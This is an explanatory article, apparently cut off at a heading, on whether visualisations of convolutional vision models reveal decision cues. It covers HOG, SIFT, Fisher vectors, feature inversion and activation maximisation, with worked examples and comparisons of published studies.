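# Visualising convolutional vision models: do the pictures reveal the cues behind a decision?

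## What do hand-designed descriptors and convolutional networks compute?

A convolutional neural network is a program that uses several layers of small numerical filters to turn the pixel values of an image into a score for each of a set of categories. Engineers choose the number and size of the filters, and training on labelled photographs adjusts their contents until the scores agree with the labels. After AlexNet, an influential network for classifying photographs, appeared in 2012, convolutional networks spread through computer vision and replaced systems with hand-designed features. These networks are accurate, but people cannot tell which property of an image led to a given answer by reading the millions of learned numbers or by looking at a high score on test images. For example, the output of a network that finds pneumonia on chest X-rays may depend on the look of the lung or on the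 metal tag that one hospital places on its films.

Researchers have tried to find the answer by making pictures. Feature inversion reconstructs an image from the numbers that a system computed from it. Feature visualisation synthesises an image that activates one part of a network as strongly as possible, usually by activation maximisation. A heatmap scores every pixel or region of a photograph for its importance to the output. Here, "visualisation" covers all three. Whether any of them identifies the property behind a decision depends on what the systems compute, and the older systems are easier to follow because one can do the calculations by hand.

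### HOG and SIFT

A descriptor is a list of numbers that a fixed, hand-designed rule computes from an image patch. *Histograms of Oriented Gradients for Human Detection* introduced the histogram of oriented gradients (HOG), a descriptor for finding people in photographs. HOG's standard input is a window 64 pixels wide and 128 high, about the shape of a standing person.

The first step measures how brightness changes at each pixel. It subtracts the left neighbour's brightness from the right neighbour's, and the upper neighbour's from the lower neighbour's. If the left and right values are 50 and 80, and the upper and lower values are 60 and 100, the differences are 30 and 40. They form an arrow, the gradient, with length $\sqrt{30^2+40^2}=50$ and a direction about 53 degrees from the horizontal. A long arrow marks a sharp edge and points at right angles to it.

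Next, the rule divides the window into cells of 8 by 8 pixels, which makes 8 cells across and 16 down. Each cell gets a histogram with nine bins, each covering 20 degrees. The bins run only from 0 to 180 degrees, so an edge from dark to light counts the same as one from light to dark. In the simplest version, every pixel adds the length of its gradient to the bin for its direction, so the pixel above adds 50 to the bin for 40 to 60 degrees. The finished histogram gives the strength of the cell's edges at each angle but not where in the cell they lie.

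The third step removes differences in contrast. Four neighbouring cells, two by two, make a block with 4 × 9 = 36 numbers. If $v$ is that list, the rule replaces it by

$$\frac{v}{\sqrt{\|v\|_2^2+\epsilon}}$$

where $\|v\|_2$ is the length of the list as a vector and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Doubling the contrast of a photograph doubles every gradient, and the division cancels the doubling (almost exactly, given $\epsilon$). Blocks overlap, since each starts one cell after the last, so there are 7 positions across and 15 down. That gives 7 × 15 × 36 = 3,780 numbers for the window. The cells alone held only 8 × 16 × 9 = 1,152. The overlap repeats most cells in four blocks, each time with a different normalisation.

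A linear classifier then multiplies each of the 3,780 numbers by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and classifies the window as containing a person if the total is above zero. The weights come from a support vector machine, which is trained to separate windows that contain people from random windows that do not, with the widest possible margin on either side of the boundary. This last step is the only part of a HOG detector that is learned from data.

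People designing the earlier steps also relied on experiment more than "hand-designed" suggests, trying a handful of settings and keeping what worked. *Histograms of Oriented Gradients for Human Detection* varied each stage and measured the effect on detection. Fine gradients, fine division of angles, fairly coarse cells and good contrast normalisation in overlapping blocks all mattered. The resulting detector separated people from background almost perfectly on the MIT pedestrian database, then an established test.

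SIFT, the scale-invariant feature transform, uses much the same ingredients, but its purpose is to recognise the same small patch in two photographs. It takes 16 by 16 gradient samples around a chosen point, at a scale that suits the point, and aligns them with the dominant gradient direction so that turning the camera makes little difference. A 4 by 4 grid of histograms, each with eight directions, then gives 4 × 4 × 8 = 128 numbers. SIFT scales these to unit length, caps each at 0.2 so that a few very strong edges cannot dominate, and scales them to unit length again. A gradient can move by up to four sample positions and still fall in the same histogram. Adding a constant to every pixel changes nothing, because gradients are differences between pixel values.

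### From many descriptors to one image vector

Each SIFT descriptor covers one patch, and a photograph may yield hundreds or thousands of descriptors, but a classifier needs a list of fixed length. In *Visual Categorization with Bags of Keypoints*, Csurka, Dance and colleagues borrowed a solution from text classification, where counting a document's words and ignoring their order is often enough to identify its subject.

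Their method first builds a vocabulary by using the k-means algorithm to group the descriptors from the training images into clusters. The centre of each cluster serves as a "visual word". For a new image, the system assigns every descriptor to the nearest centre and counts how many land on each. These counts form the image vector, usually called a bag of visual words. In their main experiment, with 1,776 images of faces, buildings, trees, cars, phones, bikes and books, the training images supplied about 640,000 descriptors. Going from 1,000 words to 2,500 lowered the error only slightly, so they used 1,000. Csurka and colleagues warned that a visual word need not have a repeatable meaning such as "eye" or "car wheel", so using hand-designed descriptors did not guarantee a readable system.

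Counting throws away a good deal. Two descriptors at opposite edges of the same cluster add the same 1 to the same count. Fisher vectors keep more, by also noting how the descriptors differ from the centre. Sánchez, Perronnin and colleagues, in *Image Classification with the Fisher Vector*, replace the clusters with a mixture of $K$ Gaussian distributions, each with a weight $w_k$, a mean $\mu_k$ and a spread $\sigma_k$. A descriptor $x_t$ belongs to each Gaussian to some degree $\gamma_t(k)$, and the degrees sum to 1. For an image with $T$ descriptors the method computes, for every Gaussian,

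$$\frac{1}{T\sqrt{w_k}}\sum_t\big(\gamma_t(k)-w_k\big),\qquad \frac{1}{T\sqrt{w_k}}\sum_t\gamma_t(k)\,\frac{x_t-\mu_k}{\sigma_k},$$

$$\frac{1}{T\sqrt{w_k}}\sum_t\gamma_t(k)\,\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\left[\frac{(x_t-\mu_k)^2}{\sigma_k^2}-1\right].$$

The first expression is a soft version of the word count, compared with the count expected under the mixture. The second gives the average direction in which the image's descriptors differ from the mean, and the third shows whether they are more or less spread out than usual. For each of the $K$ Gaussians, if a descriptor has $D$ numbers, the first expression yields one number and the others $D$ each, so the whole vector has $(2D+1)K$ numbers. With all 128 SIFT numbers and, for example, 256 Gaussians, that is 65,792, against 256 for a bag of words with a vocabulary of the same size. Sánchez and colleagues show that the bag of words is the special case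 that keeps only the part for the weights $w_k$.

Neither vector records the layout of the image. Computing separate vectors for different regions and joining them partly solves this. Sánchez and colleagues used the whole image plus its top, middle and bottom stripes. A classifier that uses the joined vector can depend on a large amount of some texture in the bottom third of the image, but hardly on the exact outline of an object.

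*Deep Learning* (LeCun, 2008), a set of slides by one of the developers of convolutional networks, describes the most common recognition system of the time as fixed features, then pooling, then a classifier. LeCun objected that the system was shallow and its features were not learned. He also granted that nothing else worked with 30 training images per class, which partly explains why people kept using it.

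### Convolution, ReLU and pooling

A convolutional layer starts from the same operation as HOG, a small filter moved across the image. At each position of a 3 by 3 filter, the layer multiplies the nine pixel values under the filter by the filter's nine weights, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and writes the result into a new grid. The weights are the same at every position. A layer has many filters and produces one grid, or channel, for each. Filters in the next layer extend across all of these channels, so they can respond to combinations, such as a vertical edge beside a patch of green. Here, "unit" means either one channel or one neuron in the later layers, where each neuron connects to every value in the layer below.

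A rectified linear unit, or ReLU, then takes the filter's output, keeps the positive numbers and replaces the negative ones with zero. Without a nonlinear step like this, a stack of filters would be equivalent to one larger linear filter. Some layers then apply pooling, which replaces a group of neighbouring values with their maximum or average.

Pooling discards information, even in a single row of pixels. For example, a filter can subtract each pixel from its right-hand neighbour. After ReLU, pooling keeps only the maximum of each successive pair of results.

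| Row of pixels | After filter and ReLU | After max pooling |
|---|---|---|
| 0 0 0 9 9 9 9 | 0 0 9 0 0 0 | 0 9 0 |
| 0 0 0 0 9 9 9 | 0 0 0 9 0 0 | 0 9 0 |
| 0 0 0 9 18 18 18 | 0 0 9 9 0 0 | 0 9 0 |
| 0 0 0 0 0 9 9 | 0 0 0 0 9 0 | 0 0 9 |

In the second row, the edge from the first row has moved by one pixel, but the output is the same. The third row is a different pattern, a ramp that ends twice as bright, and its output is also the same. (Average pooling would distinguish the ramp from the single edge, but not the first two rows from each other.) In the last row, the edge has moved one pixel further, into the next pair, and the output changes. This is why *Quick introduction to CNNs* (Kybic, 2020) describes pooling as only approximately invariant to shifts. ReLU also discards information, since a row that falls from 9 to 0 gives the same zeros as a row with no edge.

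Pooling also widens the receptive field, the part of the image that can influence a given value. After one 3 by 3 filter, the receptive field is 3 by 3 pixels. Pooling over 2 by 2 values, moving two at a time, makes it 4 by 4, and a second 3 by 3 filter makes it 8 by 8. After a few more layers, a single value can depend on most of the picture. *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks* (2015) describes AlexNet as having five convolutional layers and three fully connected ones, with a ReLU after each layer and max pooling or normalisation after some. The network's last layer gives 1,000 scores, one per category, which a final formula turns into probabilities.

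Training begins with arbitrary weights and a measure of error. The usual one, which *Towards Autonomous Navigation in Endovascular Interventions* (2025) sets out, is the cross-entropy

$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum_{i=1}^{N}y_i\log\hat y_i,$$

where $\hat y_i$ is the probability the network gives to category $i$ of $N$, and $y_i$ is 1 for the correct category and 0 for the rest. Only the correct category contributes, then. A probability of 0.5 for it costs 0.69, and a probability of 0.9 costs 0.11. Backpropagation works backwards through the layers to find how the error would change with each weight, and gradient descent moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers it. This happens over and over, on small batches of training images.

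The formula contains only the label and the probability, so no term in it favours the lung over the metal tag. If the tag is correlated with the disease in the training images, weights that respond to the tag lower the error, and gradient descent will move towards them. The same holds for the weights of a HOG detector, except that they can use only the image information that the descriptor keeps.

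### HOG as a small convolutional network

Hand-designed descriptors and convolutional networks perform similar computations. LeCun (2010) describes each stage of a convolutional network as a bank of filters, a non-linear operation, and pooling, and HOG fits that description fairly well. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, made the correspondence exact by rebuilding HOG and a densely sampled SIFT out of network layers.

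Their version of HOG distinguishes 18 directions over the full circle, 20 degrees apart, and uses one filter for each. Each filter outputs the gradient's length along the filter's direction. For the gradient of length 50 at 53 degrees, the filter for 60 degrees gives 49.6 and the one for 40 degrees gives 48.7. A gate then compares each output with the gradient's full length times the cosine of 10 degrees, here 49.2. Only the 60-degree filter's output passes, so the pixel's full gradient length of 50 goes into the 60-degree bin. Further filters with fixed weights sum the bins over cells and collect cells into blocks. The contrast step is a special case of a normalisation layer that networks of the time already used. The cap of 0.2 also reduces to a combination of linear layers and ReLUs.

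The gate is the one part that standard layers can only approximate, because its threshold rises and falls with the strength of the gradient, while an ordinary ReLU has a fixed threshold. Mahendran and Vedaldi added a special component for this, and the output of their networks is numerically indistinguishable from that of the reference software, though their variant of HOG leaves out four minor texture values.

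On this account, HOG and AlexNet differ mostly in how many layers they have and which parts are set by training. HOG filters once, with hand-written weights, and its filters are much sparser and simpler than learned ones. AlexNet repeats the operation several times and learns all its weights. These differences still matter a great deal for interpretation, because anyone can look up what the 500th HOG number measures, but finding out what the 500th channel of a deep layer measures takes experiments.

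### Where convolutional networks remain in use

Many recent vision systems are transformers, which divide an image into patches. Every patch can exchange information with every other from the first layer on, whereas a convolutional filter combines only neighbouring positions. *Hands-on Evaluation of Visual Transformers for Object Recognition and Detection* (2025) describes convolutional networks as the default for over a decade and still uses them, including the detectors Faster R-CNN and YOLO, as the benchmark for newer models.

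Convolutional networks are also still used as parts of mixed systems. Some of the models for satellite images in *Evaluation and Analysis of Deep Neural Transformers and Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) join a transformer, which computes the features, to a convolutional detector. In medicine, *Towards Autonomous Navigation in Endovascular Interventions* reports that transformers now lead on various imaging benchmarks, but lists their need for data and the computation they require as open problems. Small convolutional networks are therefore still useful. *Efficient Deep Learning for Medical Imaging* (2026), a review of models light enough for clinical use, cites recent ones that outline structures in medical scans, such as MK-UNet. However, *Edge Deep Learning in Computer Vision and Medical Diagnostics* (2026) reports that MobileViT, a transformer built for phones, beat the convolutional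 MobileNetV3 on several tasks. None of these works counts installed systems, so they are weaker evidence of hospital use than of continuing research.

### Decision cues, and three different questions

An experiment can give a precise meaning to the claim that a network "looks at" the tag on an X-ray. A decision cue is a property of the image that changes the model's decision when it is changed and everything else is held fixed. If painting out the tag and leaving the lung alone changes the diagnosis, the tag was a decision cue for that image. It would also be a spurious cue, which is a decision cue that is associated with the label in the training data but has no proper connection with the task. An intervention is a deliberate change of this kind, either to the image or to the network itself.

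Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015), in *Analyzing Classifiers*, use a similar idea to check their heatmaps. They count a region as highly relevant if most ways of altering it sharply lower the score, which they test by filling the region with random noise many times and averaging the results. This is close to the definition above but coarser, because noise destroys a region's colour, texture and outline all at once. The test therefore locates a cue without identifying it. A score can also fall a long way without the decision changing. Altering a region "with the rest held fixed" is often hard, because erasing a pedestrian's legs, for example, means putting something in their place, which may itself be a cue.

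People easily confuse three questions: what information a feature keeps, what a unit responds to, and what a decision depends on. A network might keep enough information in its middle layers to reconstruct the hospital tag, and even have a unit that responds strongly to such tags. But if later layers give that unit no weight in the diagnosis, the tag is not a decision cue, so showing that a feature keeps some information does not establish that the decision uses it. Knowing what a feature has lost can still rule cues out. For example, any classifier that receives only the pooled output in the table above must give the same answer for the first three rows, so it cannot use the exact position of the edge within its pair as a cue.

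Feature inversion addresses what information a code retains about an image. Mahendran and Vedaldi ask how far one can reconstruct an image from its code, and they contrast this with methods that trace how a particular output came about. The answer is never a single image, because many different images share nearly the same descriptor, as Vondrick, Khosla and colleagues (2015) stress in *Visualizing Object Detection Features*. Activation maximisation addresses what a unit responds to. It changes only the objective, optimising the image for the response of a chosen neuron instead of matching a whole code. Heatmaps address the decision, and Bach and colleagues describe their scores as explaining the prediction itself and not the effect of single neurons.

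In practice, researchers have not kept to these divisions. Vondrick and colleagues inverted HOG features to understand a detector's mistaken decision that a stretch of sea water was a car.

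## What does turning a feature back into an image show?

Vondrick and colleagues took a patch of sea water that a detector had labelled as a car and rebuilt a picture of it from its HOG features. The rebuilt picture looks like a car, although the patch in the original photograph does not. Whether this explains the error depends on whether the car-like edges came from the features or from the inversion method, because every method of feature inversion adds something to the picture that the features do not contain.

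### The objective and the prior

Let $\Phi$ be the function that turns an image into features, such as HOG or the first few layers of AlexNet, and let $\Phi_0$ be the features of some photograph. Feature inversion looks for an image $x$ whose features match $\Phi_0$, without access to the photograph. Mahendran and Vedaldi do this by minimising

$$\frac{\|\Phi(x)-\Phi_0\|^2}{\|\Phi_0\|^2}+\lambda R(x).$$

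The first term is the mismatch between the two sets of features. The second is the prior, a penalty $R$ on images that do not look natural, weighted by $\lambda$. The search starts from random noise and takes a few hundred steps of gradient descent, as in training, except that the weights stay fixed and the pixels change.

Without a prior the search has too much freedom. When Mahendran and Vedaldi made the penalty very weak, they found images that matched a deep layer's features accurately but had hardly any resemblance to a photograph. Their prior therefore does two things. It keeps pixel values in a normal range, and it penalises differences between neighbouring pixels. For a single row of pixels, this second penalty is

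$$\sum_j |x_{j+1}-x_j|^{\beta}.$$

With $\beta=1$, a sudden jump from 0 to 10 adds 10 to the penalty, as does a climb in ten steps of 1. With $\beta=2$, the jump adds 100 and the climb still adds 10, so the search produces gentler slopes. Mahendran and Vedaldi chose 2 because 1 left isolated spikes in the pictures, and they accepted that edges would look washed out. A soft edge in one of their reconstructions may therefore come from the penalty rather than the features.

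The search works on any representation that backpropagation can pass through. Mahendran and Vedaldi therefore rebuilt HOG and SIFT out of network layers, so that one method could invert both descriptors as well as every layer of AlexNet.

### Borrowed patches and paired dictionaries

Other inversion methods take their prior from real photographs. Weinzaepfel, Jégou and Pérez (2011) presented one in *Reconstructing an image from its local descriptors* because they were worried about privacy. People sometimes give an outside search service SIFT descriptors of their pictures instead of the pictures themselves, and the researchers wanted to know whether the service could work out what the pictures contained.

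For each descriptor of the unknown image, their method finds the most similar descriptor in a database of other photographs. It cuts out the patch that the matching descriptor came from and warps it to the position, size and orientation recorded for the original descriptor. It places large patches first and small ones on top. The method adjusts the colours of each patch to blend it seamlessly with its surroundings, and fills any remaining gaps by smooth interpolation. The main database held 1,491 holiday photographs with about 6.8 million descriptors.

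People could usually tell what the resulting pictures showed. Buildings and text came out better than plants or people, and cars were visible but their make was not. A photograph with only 63 described regions came out badly. The method reconstructed a black-and-white portrait in colour, and the main colour changed when Weinzaepfel and colleagues used a different database. SIFT contains no colour, so all of it came from the borrowed patches. Some of the texture must have come from them too, but borrowed texture is harder to spot than colour added to a black-and-white picture.

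The method of Vondrick and colleagues for HOG also learns from photographs, but it stores a compact summary instead of a database. It uses two dictionaries with matching entries. Each entry in $U$ is a small image patch, and the same entry in $V$ is the corresponding piece of HOG. Given HOG features $\phi$, the method looks for a short list of coefficients $\alpha$:

$$\alpha^*=\arg\min_\alpha \|V\alpha-\phi\|_2^2+\lambda\|\alpha\|_1,\qquad x=U\alpha^*.$$

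If the features are roughly 0.7 of entry 12 plus 0.3 of entry 80, the output is 0.7 of image patch 12 plus 0.3 of image patch 80. The penalty on $\alpha$ keeps most coefficients at zero. In an early version of the work, *Inverting and Visualizing Features for Object Detection* (2012), Vondrick, Khosla and colleagues learned roughly a thousand pairs of entries from about a million image patches. Inverting a window then took under two seconds.

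This procedure never computes the HOG features of its output picture, so it doesn't ensure that they match the original features. Mahendran and Vedaldi measured the mismatch on 100 photographs, as a percentage of the average distance between the features of two different photographs. The average error was 66% for the paired dictionaries and 28% for Mahendran and Vedaldi's own search.

### A network trained to invert

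Dosovitskiy and Brox, in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, trained a second network to do the inversion. It receives features and outputs an image, and training lowers the squared difference in pixels between that image and the original photograph. The best possible output under this rule is

$$\hat f(\phi_0)=\mathbb{E}[x\mid \phi=\phi_0],$$

the average of all natural images with the features $\phi_0$, weighted by how common they are.

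Blur in these pictures therefore shows where the features don't fully determine the image. The rows of pixels 0 0 0 9 9 9 9 and 0 0 0 0 9 9 9 give the same output after the small filter and max pooling of the previous section. If these were the only two rows with that output and were equally common, the best reconstruction would be their average, 0 0 0 4.5 9 9 9. The edge is blurred at the fourth pixel because the features don't determine whether it falls before or after that pixel.

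The average also includes whatever usually accompanies the features in photographs. Dosovitskiy and Brox computed HOG and SIFT features from greyscale images but had the network reconstruct the images in colour. It often coloured sky, sea, grass and trees correctly, but left some people grey and sometimes chose a wrong colour. From HOG, it also recovered overall brightness, which HOG's contrast normalisation should remove. To test whether some trace of brightness had survived, they multiplied the brightness of the input by 10 and by 0.1. The reconstruction hardly changed, which suggests that the network infers brightness from the pattern of edges and from what it has learned about scenes.

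The learned inverter recovered pixels from HOG features much more accurately than the other methods. Its error was 0.24, on a scale where 1 is the average distance between two test images, compared with 0.61 for the paired dictionaries and 0.63 for Mahendran and Vedaldi's search. The search had matched HOG features far better than the dictionaries, but its pixel error was slightly higher. The two measures can rank methods differently because an image can match the features closely and still have edges in the wrong place, while a good guess about a typical photograph lowers the pixel error whether or not the features support the guess.

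### What survives at each depth

Mahendran and Vedaldi's search recovers almost the original photograph from the first few layers of AlexNet. Reconstructions from the later convolutional layers show the same scene, but less and less sharply. Those from the fully connected layers show a collection of parts like the photograph's, some of them repeated or moved. Even the reconstruction from the last layer, which consists of 1,000 category scores, contains some recognisable elements of the original photograph.

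Repeating the search from different random noise shows which details of an image a layer's output does not determine. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2015), in *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images*, did this with a deeper network, VGG-VD-16. Reconstructions of a spoonbill, a wading bird, from one of the last convolutional layers differed slightly in the position of the legs. Reconstructions from the second-to-last fully connected layer showed the bird several times at different sizes, and a monkey's eye came out about 20% larger than in the original. Reconstructions of an abstract picture kept the general texture, but the corners, edges and colours were in different places each time.

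Many images can share a HOG descriptor, but they differ less than images that share features from AlexNet's last pooling layer. Vondrick and colleagues extended their method to produce several images from the same features by penalising each new image for resembling the earlier ones. With the HOG features of a man, the head and an edge in the background moved slightly between images, because a gradient can shift within its cell without changing the histogram. With the AlexNet features of a cat, the colours of the cat and the floor under it also varied.

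It is harder to say how much of the loss is due to pooling. With their weakest prior, Mahendran and Vedaldi found that the average feature error rose from 11.3% just before AlexNet's first pooling layer to 21.9% just after it, but only from 12.9% to 15.5% at the second. These errors measure how well the search (with its prior) succeeded, not how much information pooling removes, because the original photograph would have an error of zero at every layer. The last layer had the lowest error, 5.3%, but also some of the pictures least like the original, presumably because so many images produce nearly the same 1,000 numbers there.

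Dosovitskiy and Brox made a more informative comparison. They trained a second set of systems, adjusting AlexNet's weights together with the inverter's solely to reproduce the photograph. The pooling layers stayed in place. The retrained system reproduced photographs almost perfectly from the fifth convolutional layer, which the inverter for the ordinary AlexNet could not do. Much of the loss at this depth therefore comes from weights trained for classification. Fine detail disappears earlier, since even the retrained system made sizeable errors after the first layer, which moves its filters four pixels at a time and then pools. Removing the four-pixel step made the errors much smaller, so that step probably causes much of the error.

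For the ordinary AlexNet, the pixel error roughly doubled between the fifth convolutional layer and the first fully connected one. Colour and rough position still survived to the last layer in these reconstructions, whereas Mahendran and Vedaldi's search had lost both. The colour could again have come from the prior, since the same kind of inverter had produced colour from greyscale HOG. To test this, Dosovitskiy and Brox changed the hue of a photograph of a red apple to make green and blue versions, and inverted the last layer for each. The inverter recovered the colour. AlexNet's output therefore carries information about hue, because the three photographs had the same shapes and a guess from shape alone would have given the same colour every time.

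### Can people recognise inverted HOG features?

Vondrick and colleagues also tested whether people could recognise what their pictures showed. They took 2,000 windows around objects in PASCAL VOC 2011, a standard collection of photographs with 20 labelled classes, and inverted the HOG features of each. For each picture, three online workers who had passed a training course and an exam chose one of the 20 classes. Guessing would be correct 5% of the time.

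The study compared the paired dictionaries with three simpler inverters. One averages the photographs that a detector trained only on the window scores as most similar to it. Ridge regression computes the most likely image with a single linear formula. Direct search tries combinations of simple edge patterns until their HOG features match those of the window. Some workers instead saw the standard HOG diagram, which draws a small star of strokes in each cell, with brighter strokes for stronger edges. Computer vision PhD students at MIT also classified the diagrams.

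| Picture shown | Correct class | Pixel correlation with the original |
|---|---|---|
| Paired dictionaries | 38.3% | 0.637 |
| Direct search | 35.5% | 0.620 |
| Average of similar windows | 28.2% | 0.671 |
| Ridge regression | 25.8% | 0.656 |
| HOG diagram, PhD students | 23.3% | not applicable |
| HOG diagram, online workers | 19.1% | not applicable |

The paired dictionaries scored twice as high as the diagram, and workers without special training did better with them than the PhD students did with the diagram. This is good evidence that the diagram, which researchers had used for years to inspect their detectors, is a poor guide to what HOG contains. The two inverters with the highest pixel correlation helped people less, because averaging over many possible images blurs the outlines.

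Still, people chose the wrong class for more than six in ten of the best pictures. With paired dictionaries, workers recognised 68.2% of the television screens and 67.6% of the people, but only 9.1% of the potted plants. They recognised bicycles more often from the diagram (40.5%) than from paired dictionaries (30.7%), probably because the wheels make a distinctive circle of strokes.

People tended to be more accurate on the classes where a HOG-based detector was more accurate (rank correlation 0.77). Poor features would produce this pattern by limiting both people and detectors. But some classes may be harder for everyone, since potted plants, for example, vary more in shape than televisions.

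### Were the features to blame?

The deformable parts model (DPM), the detector that made the sea-water error, combines HOG templates for a whole object and for its parts. Vondrick and colleagues inverted some of its highest-scoring false alarms for people, chairs and cars. The errors look absurd in the original photographs, where the chair detector had responded to buses and the person detector to cherries, but after inversion they look like people, chairs and cars. In the 2012 version, Vondrick and colleagues concluded that "the features are to blame", and that a better learning algorithm or more training data would probably not remove these errors.

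HOG can make one scene resemble another. In a photograph of a man in a dark room, the wall, a lamp post and a chair behind him are too dark to see. HOG's contrast normalisation amplifies their faint edges, so they are clearly visible in the inverted picture. The detector's false alarms are also some evidence of this. If it had learned badly, we would expect many of its mistakes to look wrong in the inverted pictures too, but they did not.

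However, this inference has a gap, because only identical HOG features would make water and a car inseparable for every classifier. The false alarms' features only seemed similar to those of cars, based on pictures made with paired dictionaries. These dictionaries build images only from pieces learned from photographs, which favours clean, object-like edges. When Mahendran and Vedaldi compared pictures of whole detectors, the version from paired dictionaries had stronger and straighter edges, for instance along a car's roof, and they suggested the dictionary as a possible cause. Given this and the large feature error, part of the "car" in the water may have come from the inverter.

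Another experiment by Vondrick and colleagues partly answers this objection, because it required people to tell real objects from false alarms. For each of a few categories, the researchers collected around 5,000 windows from DPM's top detections on PASCAL VOC 2007, about 20% of which contained the object. Online workers saw only the inverted HOG features and judged whether each window showed, say, a chair. Twenty-five people judged each window, and their average vote was its score. The researchers ranked the windows by this score and compared the ranking with DPM's.

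Human workers matched DPM on cars, did slightly better on chairs and had their clearest advantage on cats, but they were slightly worse at finding people. When workers judged the chair windows from the original photographs, their accuracy was almost perfect.

The result for cars supports the original inference, because people know far more about cars than DPM does but had no advantage over it when they saw only the inverted features. The result for cats counts against it. People found information in the HOG features that DPM had failed to use, so at least some of DPM's errors with cats were due to its model or its training. Vondrick and colleagues accepted that detectors using HOG could still improve somewhat, though they thought DPM was already close to the limit.

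Vondrick and colleagues also took the gap between workers' performance on inverted and original chairs as a measure of what HOG discards. But the workers saw only pictures made from the HOG features, so the gap also includes whatever the inverter lost. Vondrick and colleagues treated human observers as an ideal learning algorithm for HOG, yet DPM was better than the observers at detecting people. The researchers suggest this is because humans readily see human figures in abstract drawings, even where there are none. That may well be right, but then human performance on these pictures is not an upper limit for a classifier that works on the HOG features directly.

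The experiment is also limited because it includes only windows that DPM had detected, as a footnote in the 2012 version by Vondrick and colleagues explains. It leaves out objects that DPM missed, so the results can rank the detectors but cannot give their full accuracy. A more direct test would train stronger classifiers on the same HOG features, with more data, and count how many of the false alarms remain. The human experiment suggests that blaming the features is reasonable for cars, but that for cats they are at best part of the explanation.

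### Information that is available but not used

Even a perfect inversion of the sea water would not show which edges produced the high score. The inverter receives only the features, not the weights the detector applies to them, so the inverted picture of a given window is the same for the car detector and the chair detector. It would also be the same for a car detector that relied entirely on wheels and for one that relied on the roof.

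Vondrick and colleagues tried to show a detector's weights by putting the positive ones through the inverter as if they were HOG features. The category is recognisable in most of the pictures. Mahendran and Vedaldi objected that a set of weights is not a HOG descriptor, and that usually no image has features equal to the positive weights. Leaving out the negative weights also hides every edge that counts against the category. Mahendran and Vedaldi instead applied activation maximisation to the detector's score, which takes both positive and negative weights into account.

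In a deep network, the numbers an inverter uses can even be different from the ones that determine the class. For the apple photographs, Dosovitskiy and Brox inverted AlexNet's last layer three times: with all 1,000 scores, with only the five largest, and with the five largest set to zero. The reconstruction depended little on the top five, which include the network's answer. It depended mostly on the many small scores of categories the network had rejected, and the inverter could reproduce the apple's colour mainly from these.

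Colour mattered to the network's classification of the apple. Dosovitskiy and Brox showed this by changing only the photograph's hue and comparing the network's predictions, a test that did not require the inverted pictures.

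## How are images made that show what a unit responds to?

Feature inversion uses all the activations of one photograph at once, so it reveals little about any single unit. To learn what one unit responds to, such as the 500th channel of a deep layer, researchers find or make images that activate it strongly.

The simplest method is to run many photographs through the network, record the unit's activation at every position, and cut out the patches with the highest values. The survey *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) describes the common practice of studying the nine images that activate a unit most. It compares this practice to a 1950s experiment in which Hubel and Wiesel showed images to a cat, recorded from a cell in its visual cortex, and found that bars of light at certain angles made the cell fire.

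The patches are real, so no synthesis method has added anything to them. But if all nine show a bird on a branch, the unit may respond to the bird, the branch or both, and the collection may not contain a photograph of one without the other. The nine may also show only one of several things the unit responds to. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) argue in *Feature Visualization* that synthetic images help to separate what activates a unit from what merely appears alongside it. They add that a collection of real photographs has the advantage of including images that activate the unit weakly or moderately, as well as the extremes.

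### Activation maximisation

Let $a(x)$ be the activation of the chosen unit for an image $x$. Activation maximisation looks for

$$x^*=\arg\max_x a(x).$$

As in feature inversion, the search starts from random noise and changes the pixels in small steps, but here each step follows the gradient that raises the activation:

$$x_{t+1}=x_t+\epsilon\,\frac{\partial a(x_t)}{\partial x_t}.$$

For a unit that subtracts the left pixel from the right one, the gradient is always −1 for the left pixel and +1 for the right. If both pixels start at 50 and the step size is 1, ten steps take them to 40 and 60, and the activation rises from 0 to 20. More steps would raise it further, so the search needs a limit on the pixel values, the activation or the number of steps. Erhan, Bengio and others introduced the method in 2009, and *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) still gives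 the same formulation.

The activation can come from one neuron, a channel summed over all positions, or an output class. For a class, one can maximise either its raw score or its probability. Often the easiest way to raise the probability is to lower the scores of the other classes, and Olah and colleagues got better-looking pictures by maximising the raw score. However, Nguyen and colleagues point out that an image that raises the raw score for "hartebeest", an antelope, will probably also raise the score for "impala", another antelope. The picture may therefore not show what distinguishes the two.

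People usually cannot recognise an image made only to maximise a unit's output. Nguyen and colleagues maximised the "bell pepper" output of CaffeNet, a version of AlexNet, and got an image that the network classified as a bell pepper but that looks like noise. Olah and colleagues think that pooling and filters that move several pixels at a time are an important cause of such patterns, though they don't claim to understand the patterns fully.

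A row of seven pixels shows how this can happen. A filter three pixels wide that moves two at a time covers pixels 1 to 3, 3 to 5 and 5 to 7. If all its weights are 1, the gradient of the summed output is

$$1\quad 1\quad 2\quad 1\quad 2\quad 1\quad 1,$$

because pixels 3 and 5 each lie under two positions of the filter. Every step adds this alternation to the image, although the filter itself detects nothing striped. Max pooling has a similar effect, since only the largest value in each group passes a gradient back.

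### Penalties and random transformations

The usual first way to reduce the noise is to subtract a penalty $\lambda R(x)$ from the activation, as in feature inversion. Mahendran and Vedaldi used total variation, which penalises differences between neighbouring pixels. Blurring the image slightly at every step also suppresses the noise. Both methods also weaken real edges. A bilateral filter, which smooths while preserving edges, reduces this problem.

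Penalties of this kind make small areas look more natural but do little to improve the overall arrangement. A picture for "bell pepper" may contain pieces of shiny green skin all over the image and no complete pepper. Nguyen and colleagues give two possible explanations. The network may have learned the skin but not the shape, or it may have learned both, and the search adds more skin because this is easier than arranging one whole pepper pixel by pixel. The picture doesn't show which explanation is right, so it can't establish whether shape is a decision cue.

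Another way to remove noise is to randomly shift, rotate or rescale the image slightly before each step. Olah and colleagues shifted it by up to 16 pixels, changed its size by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees, and then shifted it again by up to 8 pixels. A pattern that activates the unit only when it lines up exactly with the filters loses its effect, while an eye or a wheel keeps most of its effect. However, the resulting picture tends to hide any real dependence on exact position or angle.

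### From Fourier space to MACO

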